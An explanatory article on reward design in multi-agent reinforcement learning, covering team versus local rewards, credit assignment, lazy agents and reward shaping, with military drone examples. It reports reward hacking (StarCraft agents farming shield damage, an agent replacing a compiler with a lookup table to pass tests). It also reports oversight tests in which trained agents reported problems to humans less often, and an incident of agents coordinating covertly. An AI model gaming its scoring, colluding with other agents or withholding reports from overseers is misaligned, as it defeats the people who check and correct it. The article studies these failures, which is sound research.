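# Local and team rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents come to work against the team's objective, and what that means for military swarms

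## What each agent is rewarded for, and three ways the team's objective is lost

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. At each step, an agent receives observations and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. During training, an algorithm scores what happened with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high rewards more common. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) lists applications including autonomous vehicles, traffic control, communication networks, groups of robots and multiplayer games.

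When a system has several agents, the designer must decide whose result each agent's reward measures. The reward can be the team's result (the team reward, G), the agent's own result (the local reward, P), the agent's measured contribution, or a share of the team's value that the algorithm learns. Many designers choose the team reward because it is easy to write. Huh and Mohapatra note that individual rewards can be hard to define in tasks where a single score for everyone is trivial to define. Much of the literature reserves "cooperative" for teams that share one reward, so a team of agents with local rewards may not count as cooperative in this technical sense, even if its task looks cooperative.

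### Values, choices and credit

A reward scores one step, but an action also has later consequences. Many methods therefore learn a Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation. After each step, the algorithm moves the Q-value a little way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next situation (usually discounted for delay). If the task ends after a single choice, there is no next situation, and the Q-value becomes a running average of the rewards that followed the action. In that case, with a starting value of 0 and a step size of 0.1, an action that always gives a reward of 10 has a Q-value of 1 after one try and 1.9 after two, and the value approaches 10 with further tries.

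The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is called the greedy choice. During training it also sometimes takes random actions, because it can't get a useful estimate for an action it never tries. A second family, policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. With either family, the designer has to decide what to reward.

When several agents act at once, the combination of their actions is called the joint action, and the team's result usually depends on the whole combination. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with seven actions each have more than 280 million. A single score for the joint action doesn't show which agent earned it, and working that out is called credit assignment. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points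 out that a designer can always combine individual rewards into one team reward, but cannot recover the individual rewards from the combined number. Long tasks add to the difficulty because the algorithm must divide credit among the steps as well as among the agents. A battle, for example, may last hundreds of steps and return only a win or a loss.

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can have more information than any agent will have in the field. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) built a widely used test of this kind from battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and observes only a circle around that unit, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The training algorithm has the position and condition of every unit on the map. Researchers call this centralised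 training with decentralised execution, because agents train with shared information but act on their own observations once deployed. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces the approach to research on planning and, before that, to theories of team decision-making from the 1950s, but knows of no formal definition.

Rewards act during training. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separates the agent from the algorithm for this reason. The algorithm uses rewards to compare policies; the agent's policy does not take reward as an input, so the agent can operate where no reward exists at all. After training in the usual value-based methods, each agent keeps its own network and makes the greedy choice from that network's output. A deployed agent normally runs a fixed policy in this way.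 Nobody pays a drone in flight for reaching a site. Its training favoured settings of the network that send it there, and those settings stay as they are. A designer who discovers a bad reward after deployment has to train again, since editing the reward changes nothing in machines already in use. (Some agents do go on learning in the field, and for them the reward still matters.)

The reward hypothesis, a long-standing idea in the field, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In what follows, an agent's goal means what its training selects for, which implies nothing about the agent's inner aims. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly uses "motivation" to mean a model of an AI's inputs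 and outputs that helps predict its decisions, without asserting that any mechanism inside the AI resembles a motivation.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and argues that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. Its author later limited the argument to policy gradient methods that learn no model of their environment, so it does not settle the question for agents that choose actions by Q-value. What follows does not depend on whether the essay is right, because two drones that crowd onto one site fail the team whether or not they represent reward internally.

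### Two drones and two sites

Drones A and B each choose one of two sites to cover. Site X is worth 10 and site Y is worth 6, and a site counts only once even if both drones cover it. The team reward G is the total value of the sites covered. The local reward P gives each drone the value of the site it covers.

| | B covers X | B covers Y |
|---|---|---|
| A covers X | G = 10 (A gets P = 10, B gets P = 10) | G = 16 (A gets P = 10, B gets P = 6) |
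| A covers Y | G = 16 (A gets P = 6, B gets P = 10) | G = 6 (A gets P = 6, B gets P = 6) |

Under the local reward P, each drone gets 10 at X and 6 at Y, whatever the other does. Training on P therefore sends both drones to X, and the team gets 10 when it could have had 16. Each drone still receives 10, the maximum under P. The two local rewards add up to 20, double the team reward, because P counts site X once for each drone. More training will not help. If B moved to Y, the team reward would rise by 6 but B's own reward would fall by 4, so the learning algorithm steers B back to X.

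Making the individual rewards add up to the team's score can help a lot in a one-step task with no double counting, but it is not enough in longer tasks. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when an algorithm splits rewards among the agents, one agent's action can change the situations its teammates face later, and so the rewards they collect. An agent that learns only from its own share has no reason to take account of this effect, even when the shares sum exactly to the whole.

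### Factoredness and learnability

Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer, who study rewards for teams of learning agents, quantify two properties that a designer wants in an agent's reward. Actions that raise the agent's reward should also raise the team reward, and the agent's reward should respond to the agent's own actions.

Their degree of factoredness measures agreement in direction. Take two situations, z and z′, that differ only in what one agent does, and write g for that agent's reward. Then

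F = Σ u[(g(z) − g(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] / Σ 1

where both sums run over all such pairs of situations, and u is 1 if the product in the brackets is positive and 0 if it is not. The product is positive when g and G rise together or fall together. F is therefore the share of comparisons in which the agent's reward and the team reward agree about which action is better. A reward that scores 1 (leaving ties aside) is factored, or aligned: it rises exactly when the team reward rises, for any change that one agent makes while the others stay put.

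For drone B under the local reward there are two comparisons, one for each place where A might be.

- With A at Y, moving B from Y to X raises P from 6 to 10 and raises G from 6 to 16. They agree.
- With A at X, moving B from Y to X raises P from 6 to 10 and lowers G from 16 to 10. They disagree.

So F is one half. By symmetry it is one half for A too.

Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour compared with the behaviour of the others. In situation z it is

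L(z) = E|g(z) − g(z with this agent's action changed)| / E|g(z) − g(z with the others' actions changed)|

where E is the average over the possible changes. Under the local reward, changing B's site changes B's reward by 4 and changing A's site changes it by nothing. The denominator is zero and L has no upper limit: from B's side the signal contains no noise from A at all. Under the team reward the ratio is much lower. Start with both drones at X: a switch by B changes G by 6, and so does a switch by A, which gives a learnability of 1. With A at X and B at Y it is 0.6, because a switch by B costs the team 6 and a switch by A costs it 10.

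In this example, the local reward is perfectly learnable but only half factored, while the team reward G is fully factored but less learnable. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the agent's own action, so it must rank X and Y the same way wherever A is. G's ranking of X and Y changes with where A is, so any perfectly learnable reward for B will be wrong in one of the two comparisons, whatever values the designer picks.

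*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* states the general result that a system usually cannot have both perfect factoredness and perfect learnability. Its example is a team reward equal to one agent's number multiplied by a number the other agents set. If the others' number is negative, an agent that learns to raise its own number lowers the team reward every time it does so. The paper calls this condition "anti-factored", and drone B is in it whenever A is at X. Difference rewards, which subtract from G what the team would have scored without the agent, are one attempt to get most of both properties.

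A team can still do well when its rewards have a factoredness of one half. Suppose the designer rewards A only for covering X and B only for covering Y. Each reward still depends on one drone's action alone and has a factoredness of one half, yet the drones now split up and the team gets its 16. The reward most needs to agree with G near the joint action where the team settles, and at the split it does. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* makes a related recommendation, which is to give factoredness more and more weight as learning approaches a Nash equilibrium (a joint action from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its action alone). However, to choose these two rewards, the designer had to work out beforehand the best assignment, which the drones were supposed to learn.

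*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) offers a more recent measure, based on size instead of direction. It defines misalignment as the largest gap, across all cases, between the reward that results from splitting a task into independent parts and the reward for the task as a whole. If the split reward for the drones is the sum of their local rewards, the largest gap is 10, which occurs when both cover X and the sum is 20 while G is 10. Adding 100 to every reward an agent receives increases the gap by about 100 but doesn't change the ranking of the agent's actions, and so doesn't change its factoredness. In a one-step choice like this one, the ranking determines whether agents will act against the team's objective. The size of the gap is more useful for bounding how much a team could lose by training on the split reward.

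### Three ways to lose the objective

The local reward is only one of the reasons both drones can end up at X. These causes need different fixes, and describing them all as "the agents did not cooperate" hides the differences.

The earlier example shows reward misalignment, in which an agent's reward ranks its actions differently from the team reward. The agent learns the ranking it was trained on, so this failure can happen even when the agent learns perfectly. In the example, better learning only gets both drones to X sooner, so the fix is to change the reward.

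Now suppose the designer drops P and gives both drones G. Each drone learns its own Q-values without regard to the other, and early in training both still pick sites at random. B's average reward at X is 13, because it gets 10 when A is also there and 16 when A is at Y. Its average at Y is 11, because it gets 16 when A is at X and 6 when A is also at Y. A's averages are the same. If both drones then choose greedily, they both go to X, and the team again gets 10. This is a learned-value error, in which the drones receive the right reward but their learned Q-values lead them to a worse joint action.

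Those averages would keep changing. Once A goes to X most of the time, B's Q-value for X falls towards 10, below its value for Y. But A's Q-values change in the same way at the same time, so both drones may switch together. More generally, according to Amato, the values an independent learner acquires depend on what its teammates happened to do during training, and because the teammates are changing too, those values may never settle.

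The difficulty remains if each drone is optimistic and keeps only the best reward it has ever seen for each site, on the grounds that a teammate's random choice caused the bad results. A and B then each have 16 for both X and Y. These values are correct, since either site can be part of a perfect split, but they leave each drone with a tie. If both drones choose the same site, the team gets 10 or 6. Amato gives this as a general limit on individual Q-values, because when several joint policies are equally good, agents need some other way to choose parts of the same one. Distributed Q-learning, an early algorithm, provides one by storing the action that produced the best value when that value first appeared. It reaches the best joint policy in the limit, but only if every agent observes the full situation and outcomes are not random.

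Value decomposition methods such as VDN and QMIX instead train the agents' Q-values together, as parts of one estimate of the team's Q-value. They too can fail when one agent's best action depends on what another is doing at that moment. Fixing any of these failures requires changing the learning algorithm, not the reward.

The last kind of divergence is the specification gap, where the team reward itself differs from what the people in charge want. One example comes from the StarCraft benchmark. Its stated aim is to win battles, and it measures success by the share of battles won. Because an untrained team rarely wins, the default reward, which all the agents share, also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for victory. Enemy units of the Protoss race have shields that grow back if nobody hits them for a while.

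In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, the benchmark's lead author Mikayel Samvelyan recalls how the agents responded to this reward. When they had the chance to destroy a Protoss unit, they would hold off, let its shields recover, and then shoot them down again. Damage to shields earned points, so the agents could earn more by leaving the enemy alive. The account gives no figures, so it does not show how many battles the agents lost this way.

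Every agent in that team had the team reward, the team scored well on it, and no agent was at odds with its teammates. Dharna and colleagues class the episode as reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and compare it to a well-known single-agent case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about 20 percent on average.

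How to label the StarCraft case depends partly on what G, the team reward, refers to. If G is the share of battles won, the damage reward was a misaligned reward that all the agents happened to share. Here, G means the reward the agents actually received, so the fault lies in G. This definition is useful in practice because it directs attention to the people who wrote the reward rather than to a supposed conflict among the agents.

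The two drones can also have a specification gap. Suppose their commander cares most about never losing sight of X, and would rather have two drones there in case one fails. Under G as written, the split is worth 16 and two drones at X are worth 10, so a team that learns perfectly will leave only one drone at X. The degree of factoredness will not reveal this problem, because it compares each agent's reward with G, and the two can agree in every comparison even when G is wrong. Someone has to compare G with what the commander meant, which in military practice is set out in the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, written for subordinates to follow when the plan fails.

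## Giving every agent the team's reward

If every agent receives the team reward G, factoredness is 1 by definition and reward misalignment cannot occur. The designer doesn't have to estimate each agent's contribution, work out what would have happened without an agent, or check individual rewards for double counting. G also makes the best result stable. Once one drone covers site X and the other covers site Y, a drone that moves alone lowers the team's reward and therefore its own.

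Two results from StarCraft and one from language models suggest that a single reward for the whole team often contains enough information about each member, despite the long-standing objection that it contains too little.

### Learning without dividing the credit

A policy gradient method compares G with its expected value. If G was higher, the method makes every action that every agent took a little more likely, and if G was lower, a little less likely. The update from a single trial is crude, because what drone A happened to do also affects whether drone B's action becomes more or less likely. Over many trials A's influence averages out, leaving the slope of the team's expected score with respect to B's policy, even though the algorithm never computes B's contribution.

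Suppose both drones again start by choosing between X and Y at random. X has the higher average reward for each of them, so the method makes X more likely for both. When A covers X 62.5 percent of the time, X and Y both average 12.25 for B, and above that point Y is better for B. If A is then slightly more likely than B to choose X, even by chance, the updates widen the gap until A always covers X and B always covers Y, and the team gets 16. Because the changes are gradual, one drone can settle before the other, which greedy switching doesn't allow.

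Giving every agent the team's reward makes each agent's learning signal noisy, because the reward also depends on what its teammates do. Suppose a drone's useful work adds 1 to the team's score, while its teammates' choices make that score vary with a standard deviation of 10. The algorithm needs about 200 trials with the drone working and 200 with it idling before the standard error of the estimated difference falls to 1, the size of the difference. If each teammate adds independent variation, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of teammates. Bagnell and Ng proved a worst-case bound that grows in the same way. Comparisons on simulated rovers measure how much of the noise a different reward can remove.

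In practice the noise has been less damaging than theory suggested. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set limit in each round of updates, 20 percent in their experiments. In their independent version, IPPO, each unit learns from the team reward and its own observations, with no estimate of who contributed what. IPPO clearly beat QMIX, a leading value decomposition method, on three hard maps. Without the limit it did poorly on all six maps they examined, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They argue that the limit stops each agent from overreacting while its teammates are also changing.

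In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison and tuned QMIX as thoroughly as PPO. IPPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on 21 of 23 StarCraft maps. Many of the gaps were small, but on a map where six units face eight, IPPO won 84.4 percent of battles and QMIX 9.4 percent, though IPPO's results varied widely between training runs. Yu and colleagues also tested MAPPO, in which the part of the algorithm that predicts G can use information from the whole battlefield during training. This helped most with the largest team, on a map with 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8 percent of battles and IPPO 69.5 percent. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the two scored nearly the same with two players, but with five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

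Implementation accounts for some of these differences. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a win rate of 0 for MAPPO on the map "corridor", where Yu and colleagues later got 100 percent. Yu and colleagues judged the earlier IPPO results worse than QMIX overall. Neither paper tests the choice of reward, because QMIX trains on the same team reward. They show that an algorithm often doesn't need to divide G among the agents. StarCraft's default team reward also gives the agents feedback throughout a battle, because it includes points for damage.

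Packet routing is a less favourable case for team rewards. In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) trained routers to split traffic so that the busiest link used as little of its capacity as possible. With a team reward based on the busiest link in the whole network, 3 of 10 training runs converged in a simple network and 1 of 10 in a complex one. With rewards based only on each router's own links, 5 of 10 converged in the simple network and 3 of 10 in the complex one. The numbers are small, and Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Their team reward is also unusually hard to learn from, because it doesn't change when a router relieves any link except the busiest.

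### Avalon-M1: a language-model organisation with one shared score

Language models make the credit problem much larger, because an agent may write many thousands of words before the team gets a result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a team of language-model agents on a shared reward anyway. A single model with 120 billion parameters plays every member of an organisation. One copy acts as CEO. It reads the task, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as "Data Engineer". The agents share files and a message board. Because they all have the same weights, they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far.

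Training works on groups of 16 attempts at the same task. For each attempt, the algorithm adds up all the agents' rewards and compares the total with the group's average. It applies the result, called the advantage, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that any agent wrote in that attempt. If the organisation did better than average, a specialist that spent an hour on a useless file gets the same reinforcement as the one that solved the problem.

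The reward combines the task's score with penalties for faulty tool calls and a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. The designers also set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Only reward earned before the limit counts, so dividing the work increases the reward when it gets more done in time.

Other developers have avoided training a whole team this way. According to Zarov and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the agent that assigns the work and froze its helpers, citing instability and the difficulty of telling which agent deserved credit. In Avalon-M1, all the agents trained together across 147 environments, and the average score across 16 held-out benchmarks and four team sizes rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent.

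After training, the eight-hire organisation beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But the organisation also produces far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues ran two controls. In one, a single agent could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

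| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation, up to eight hires | One agent, matched tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| DRACO-Internal (research) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
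| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Almost all of the gain on the proofs comes from the extra tokens. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent and a token-matched control was available, the control recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the organisation scored less than a point higher than the eight separate agents. Its clearer advantage is speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the token-matched agent's time and just over half the separate agents' time, as calculated from token counts and tool time.

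The organisations also changed how they worked, although no reward referred to any particular role. In software-building tasks, lead roles grew from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent, and these leads wrote much of the central code themselves. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. A division of labour can therefore develop under a single shared score, at least where the designers first supply a CEO, job titles and a message board.

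Spreading one advantage over as many as millions of tokens gives a very noisy signal, and training needed large batches to cope with it. Zarov and colleagues doubt that large batches alone would be enough for hundreds of agents. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments for comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of the collective reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. They offer the method as a baseline for later ones. Their results show that a flat team reward can train a useful organisation, but not whether estimating each agent's contribution would train a better one.

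### Lazy agents

A team reward can leave one agent idle while the others work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They saw it when a single central program learned to control two agents in a maze. Once one agent had picked up a useful policy, the other's random trials mostly got in the way and lowered the team reward, so the program learned to keep that agent inactive. They give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns not to shoot and gets no better at it.

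Later papers use "lazy" for an agent that is rewarded for other agents' work. Mao and colleagues describe lazy agents as receiving more than they contribute. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly define laziness as badly behaving agents earning positive reward from others' good behaviour.

An agent trained only on the team reward G does better by working usefully than by idling, even though it also receives reward it did not earn. The learning algorithm responds to the difference between what the agent receives when it works and when it idles, and under G that difference is exactly what its work adds. Free-riding in the economist's sense requires something more, such as a personal penalty for working combined with only a fraction of the gain. An agent that receives the whole of G and nothing else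 has neither. If it ends up idle, it has failed to learn that useful work raises G, either because noise hides its contribution or because its early attempts do harm before they do good.

One remedy is to give all the agents the same network, so that each learns from the others' experience. In Sunehag and colleagues' Fetch task, two agents carry objects back through a narrow corridor and do best if one collects while the other returns. Agents with separate networks suffered from laziness even with value decomposition. Agents that shared a network and received a label for their role learned the task perfectly.

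Without the label, two agents with the same network and the same observations must have the same policy, so two such drones could not learn to split between X and Y. At best, each would independently choose X 62.5 percent of the time, for an average of 12.25 instead of 16. In Avalon-M1, the CEO's role descriptions serve the same purpose as the label.

A shared network does not guarantee that every member of a team is useful on a given task. Avalon's specialists planned or offered help in 10 percent of team attempts early in training and nearly 60 percent late in training, but offering help is not the same as contributing, and the method never estimates contributions. On the olympiad proofs, organisations of up to four hires scored 45.2 percent and those of up to eight scored 39.0 percent. Idle members could explain that drop, as could time spent coordinating. On long tasks, coordination took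 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight.

### When only a joint change helps

Because factoredness considers changes by one agent at a time, it is no guide to improvements that need two agents to change together.

Suppose each of two observer drones can either work alone at its own small site, which is worth 3, or go to a large site, which is worth 20 but needs both drones.

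| | B at its solo site | B at the joint site |
|---|---|---|
| A at its solo site | G = 6 | G = 3 |
| A at the joint site | G = 3 | G = 20 |

With both drones at their solo sites, G is 6. If either moves alone, G falls to 3, but if both move, it rises to 20. Each drone's reward is G, so moving alone lowers its reward. The team can therefore stay at 6 indefinitely even though the reward is perfectly factored.

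Whether it gets stuck there depends on how the drones explore. If B goes to the joint site with probability q, A's average reward is 3 + 17q at the joint site and 6 − 3q at its solo site. The joint site has the higher average only when q is above 15 percent. If both drones choose between the two sites at random, each averages 11.5 at the joint site and 4.5 at its solo site, so they learn to go to the joint site. But if each drone has nine solo sites instead of one, random choice takes B to the joint site only a tenth of the time, and A averages 4.7 there and 5.7 at a solo site. Both drones learn to avoid the joint site, and as each goes there less often, the other's average reward there falls further.

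In this failure, called relative overgeneralisation, an agent undervalues an action that belongs to the best joint plan because its estimate averages over teammates who have not yet learned to do their part. The error is in the learned values, since G is highest when the drones choose the joint site together. It can also arise after the drones have learned their solo sites. If they now make random moves 10 percent of the time, half of those moves go to the joint site, so q is 5 percent and the joint site averages only 3.85, against 5.85 for staying put.

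Penalties for failed attempts widen the range of q over which the joint site looks worse. If a lone visit to the joint site also reduced the team's reward by 10, making G −7, the joint site would look better only when q was above 32.5 percent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on a game of this kind, a stag hunt that penalises hunters who fail to act together, and found it prone to relative overgeneralisation.

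They saw no sign of it holding IPPO back in StarCraft, and asked whether it matters much in practice. As an explanation, they suggested that a long task can turn one simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. For example, if drone A goes to the joint site and waits, the team gets 3 instead of 6 for a step. Drone B, seeing A there, can then raise G from 3 to 20 by moving alone. The team gets 23 over the two steps, compared with 12 if both drones stay at their solo sites. This works only if B can observe A, if the team loses little reward while A waits, and if training gives later rewards enough weight to make up for that loss. It doesn't work in a mission where both drones must commit at once, out of contact with each other.

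Training a team on a shared reward does not necessarily teach its members to take such risks together either. Zarov and colleagues put eight Avalon agents through a three-round stag hunt they had not trained on. At least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing the hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 percent early in training to 56 percent at the end, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not use more openly self-interested language. Each agent received its own payoff, so the test does not reproduce the drones' problem exactly, but the agents described the same obstacle, uncertainty about whether enough others would join.

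### What the shared score leaves out

If G is flawed, a factored reward is flawed too. In one Avalon environment, organisations had to write a C compiler, which was scored on test programs. One agent ran an existing compiler on the practice programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. The table scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt had scored 289. Altering the test programs more thoroughly made the table fail on 98.6 percent of them. A collective advantage gives every agent's tokens the same credit, so a trick like this also reinforces whatever the rest of the team was doing at the time.

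G can also fail because it leaves something out. Zarov and colleagues looked for this in three oversight scenarios, running each one 30 times at each of ten points in training.

- In the takeover scenario, agents could revoke a human committee's control, or raise concerns with the committee or an independent inspector-general. No agent took control in any of the 300 runs. Early in training, every run included at least one report to the inspector-general, but from step 100 of 200 onwards at most 7 percent included any report or petition.
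- In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed them to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service. The designers based it on an incident in July 2026, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. Avalon's agents never joined in. The share of runs in which one of them told the evaluation team fell from 77 percent to 20 percent by step 100, and to zero by the end.
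- In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report for a product that was a known fire risk. At least 99 percent refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68 percent to below 40, returned to 68, and finished at 53, which is not a statistically significant change over the whole of training.

The agents continued to refuse in all three scenarios, but reporting to humans declined persistently in two of them. For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack runs, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97 to 100 percent of cases through step 180, even after almost none did so. By step 200, that share had fallen to 70 percent.

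Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. That would be a specification gap, since people want problems reported and G did not include this. They state that their experiments do not isolate the cause. They had no single-agent training run for comparison, so the collective reward may not be responsible, and they cite earlier work in which lone agents also reported less when tasks were more complex or offered other courses of action. In the cyberattack scenario, the model playing the other agents also changed for the last three checkpoints, although reporting had collapsed well before then. They plan to try rewarding external reporting in later training.

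## Giving each agent its own reward, and shaping it

An agent rewarded for its own result doesn't have to wait for its teammates' effects on the score to average out. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, make the strongest case for such rewards in large teams. They prove that a learner that sees only the team's score can need trials roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If the learner also sees every agent's local reward, the number of trials can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the team's size.

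### The counting argument

The proof uses a one-step game in which each of n agents picks one of two actions. For each agent, a coin toss decides beforehand which action earns 1 and which earns 0. The team reward is the average of these local rewards. That average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of team rewards. A learner that makes no random choices turns each sequence into one final list of the agents' actions, so it can end with at most (n + 1)^m different lists.

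Any particular list is right for about half the agents, and the chance that it is right for 90 percent or more is at most e^(−0.32n). The chance that even one of the lists within the learner's reach is that good is therefore at most (n + 1)^m × e^(−0.32n). When this product is below 1/4, the learner fails in most versions of the game. To get within 5 percent of the best score in every version, it needs at least

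m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials, where the logarithms are natural. The same bound holds for the average performance of learners that do make random choices.

With 100,000 agents, the formula gives about 2,780 trials. Bagnell and Ng's example is a network of 100,000 traffic lights that gets one trial a day, so those trials would take more than seven years. (Their figure is 100,000 days, which leaves out the logarithm in the denominator.) If the learner could see each light's own reward, one day would be enough in this game, because each light should keep its action if it gets 1 and switch to the other if it gets 0.

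Noise makes learning from local rewards only slightly harder. Suppose each local reward is wrong a fifth of the time, as in one of Bagnell and Ng's demonstrations, and each agent goes with the majority of its evidence. The chance that an agent is still wrong after m trials is at most 0.8^m. For a 95 percent chance that every agent is right, 400 agents need at most 41 trials and 100,000 agents need at most 66.

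The lower bound matters much less for small teams. It is about 46 trials for 1,000 agents, 7 for 100, and less than one for 10. It also describes a worst case in which knowing one agent's right action reveals nothing about another's. Agents that share a network and can use the same skills only partly face that problem. This helps explain how a team reward can work as well as it does in StarCraft without contradicting the theorem.

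### Local reward as data and as objective

Bagnell and Ng's learner uses local rewards as data, but its objective is the team's total reward. The logarithmic result is therefore not a recommendation to let each agent pursue its own reward. The learner first runs an exploration policy and records what happens to each agent and its neighbours. From these records it estimates each agent's local reward and the probabilities of changes in each agent's situation. It then solves the whole estimated model for the policy that maximises the average reward of all the agents.

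The number of trials grows slowly because each agent's local model has a fixed size. Adding agents adds more models to estimate, but each trial supplies data for all of them. Extra trials are needed only to keep down the chance that one of the many estimates is badly wrong, and that chance falls exponentially with more data.

This assumes that each agent directly affects only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that the exploration policy visits every combination of neighbouring situations often enough. It also assumes that the team reward is the average of the local rewards. Drones that all use one radio channel, or that can all crowd onto one target, may not have small neighbourhoods. Even when the assumptions hold, solving the estimated model takes a lot of computation, as Bagnell and Ng acknowledge.

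A variant of the drone example shows the difference between using local rewards as data and using them as an objective. Suppose site Y is worth 4 instead of 6, and two drones at the same site each get half its value. The local rewards now add up exactly to the team reward G. If A is at X, B gets 5 by joining it and 4 by going to Y. If B maximises its own reward, it goes to X and the team gets 10. A learner that uses the same rewards as data adds them up, finds that a split is worth 14, and sends B to Y.

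Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that learned directly from local rewards. The task was to keep a ring of computers running by rebooting machines, where a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Each agent learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and received only the rewards of its neighbourhood. These agents needed about the same number of examples at every team size tested, up to more than 100 agents, while agents trained on the team reward needed a number roughly proportional to team size. But Bagnell and Ng warn that learning from local rewards is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative policy, because an agent has no reason to protect machines whose rewards it never receives.

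Like the logarithmic learner, the algorithms in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) take individual rewards as input, such as a reward for the footballer who scores, and maximise the group's total. They maximise the total because agents that each maximise their own reward may not cooperate well.

### Shaping one agent's reward

Even a local reward can come too late to help much. A drone may fly for several minutes before it covers a site, and one following a random policy may never get there. Designers therefore add terms that reward progress, such as a bonus for approaching a target, and the result is called a shaped reward. Rewards for simulated air combat contain many such terms.

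In an example from Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a cyclist is a few steps from a goal worth 100 and loses 1 for every step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. The cyclist now earns 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, a gain of 1 for each round trip. With enough time, riding back and forth earns more than reaching the goal.

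Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that an agent cannot farm in this way. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

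F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the algorithm gives to a reward one step later. An agent that moves to a situation with a higher potential gains, and it loses that gain if it moves back. In the cycling example, let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2, a step back costs 4, and the round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

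The general proof works by the same cancellation. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards over a whole sequence of situations, the potential of each situation after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. The agent's choices cannot change that amount, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other added bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward.

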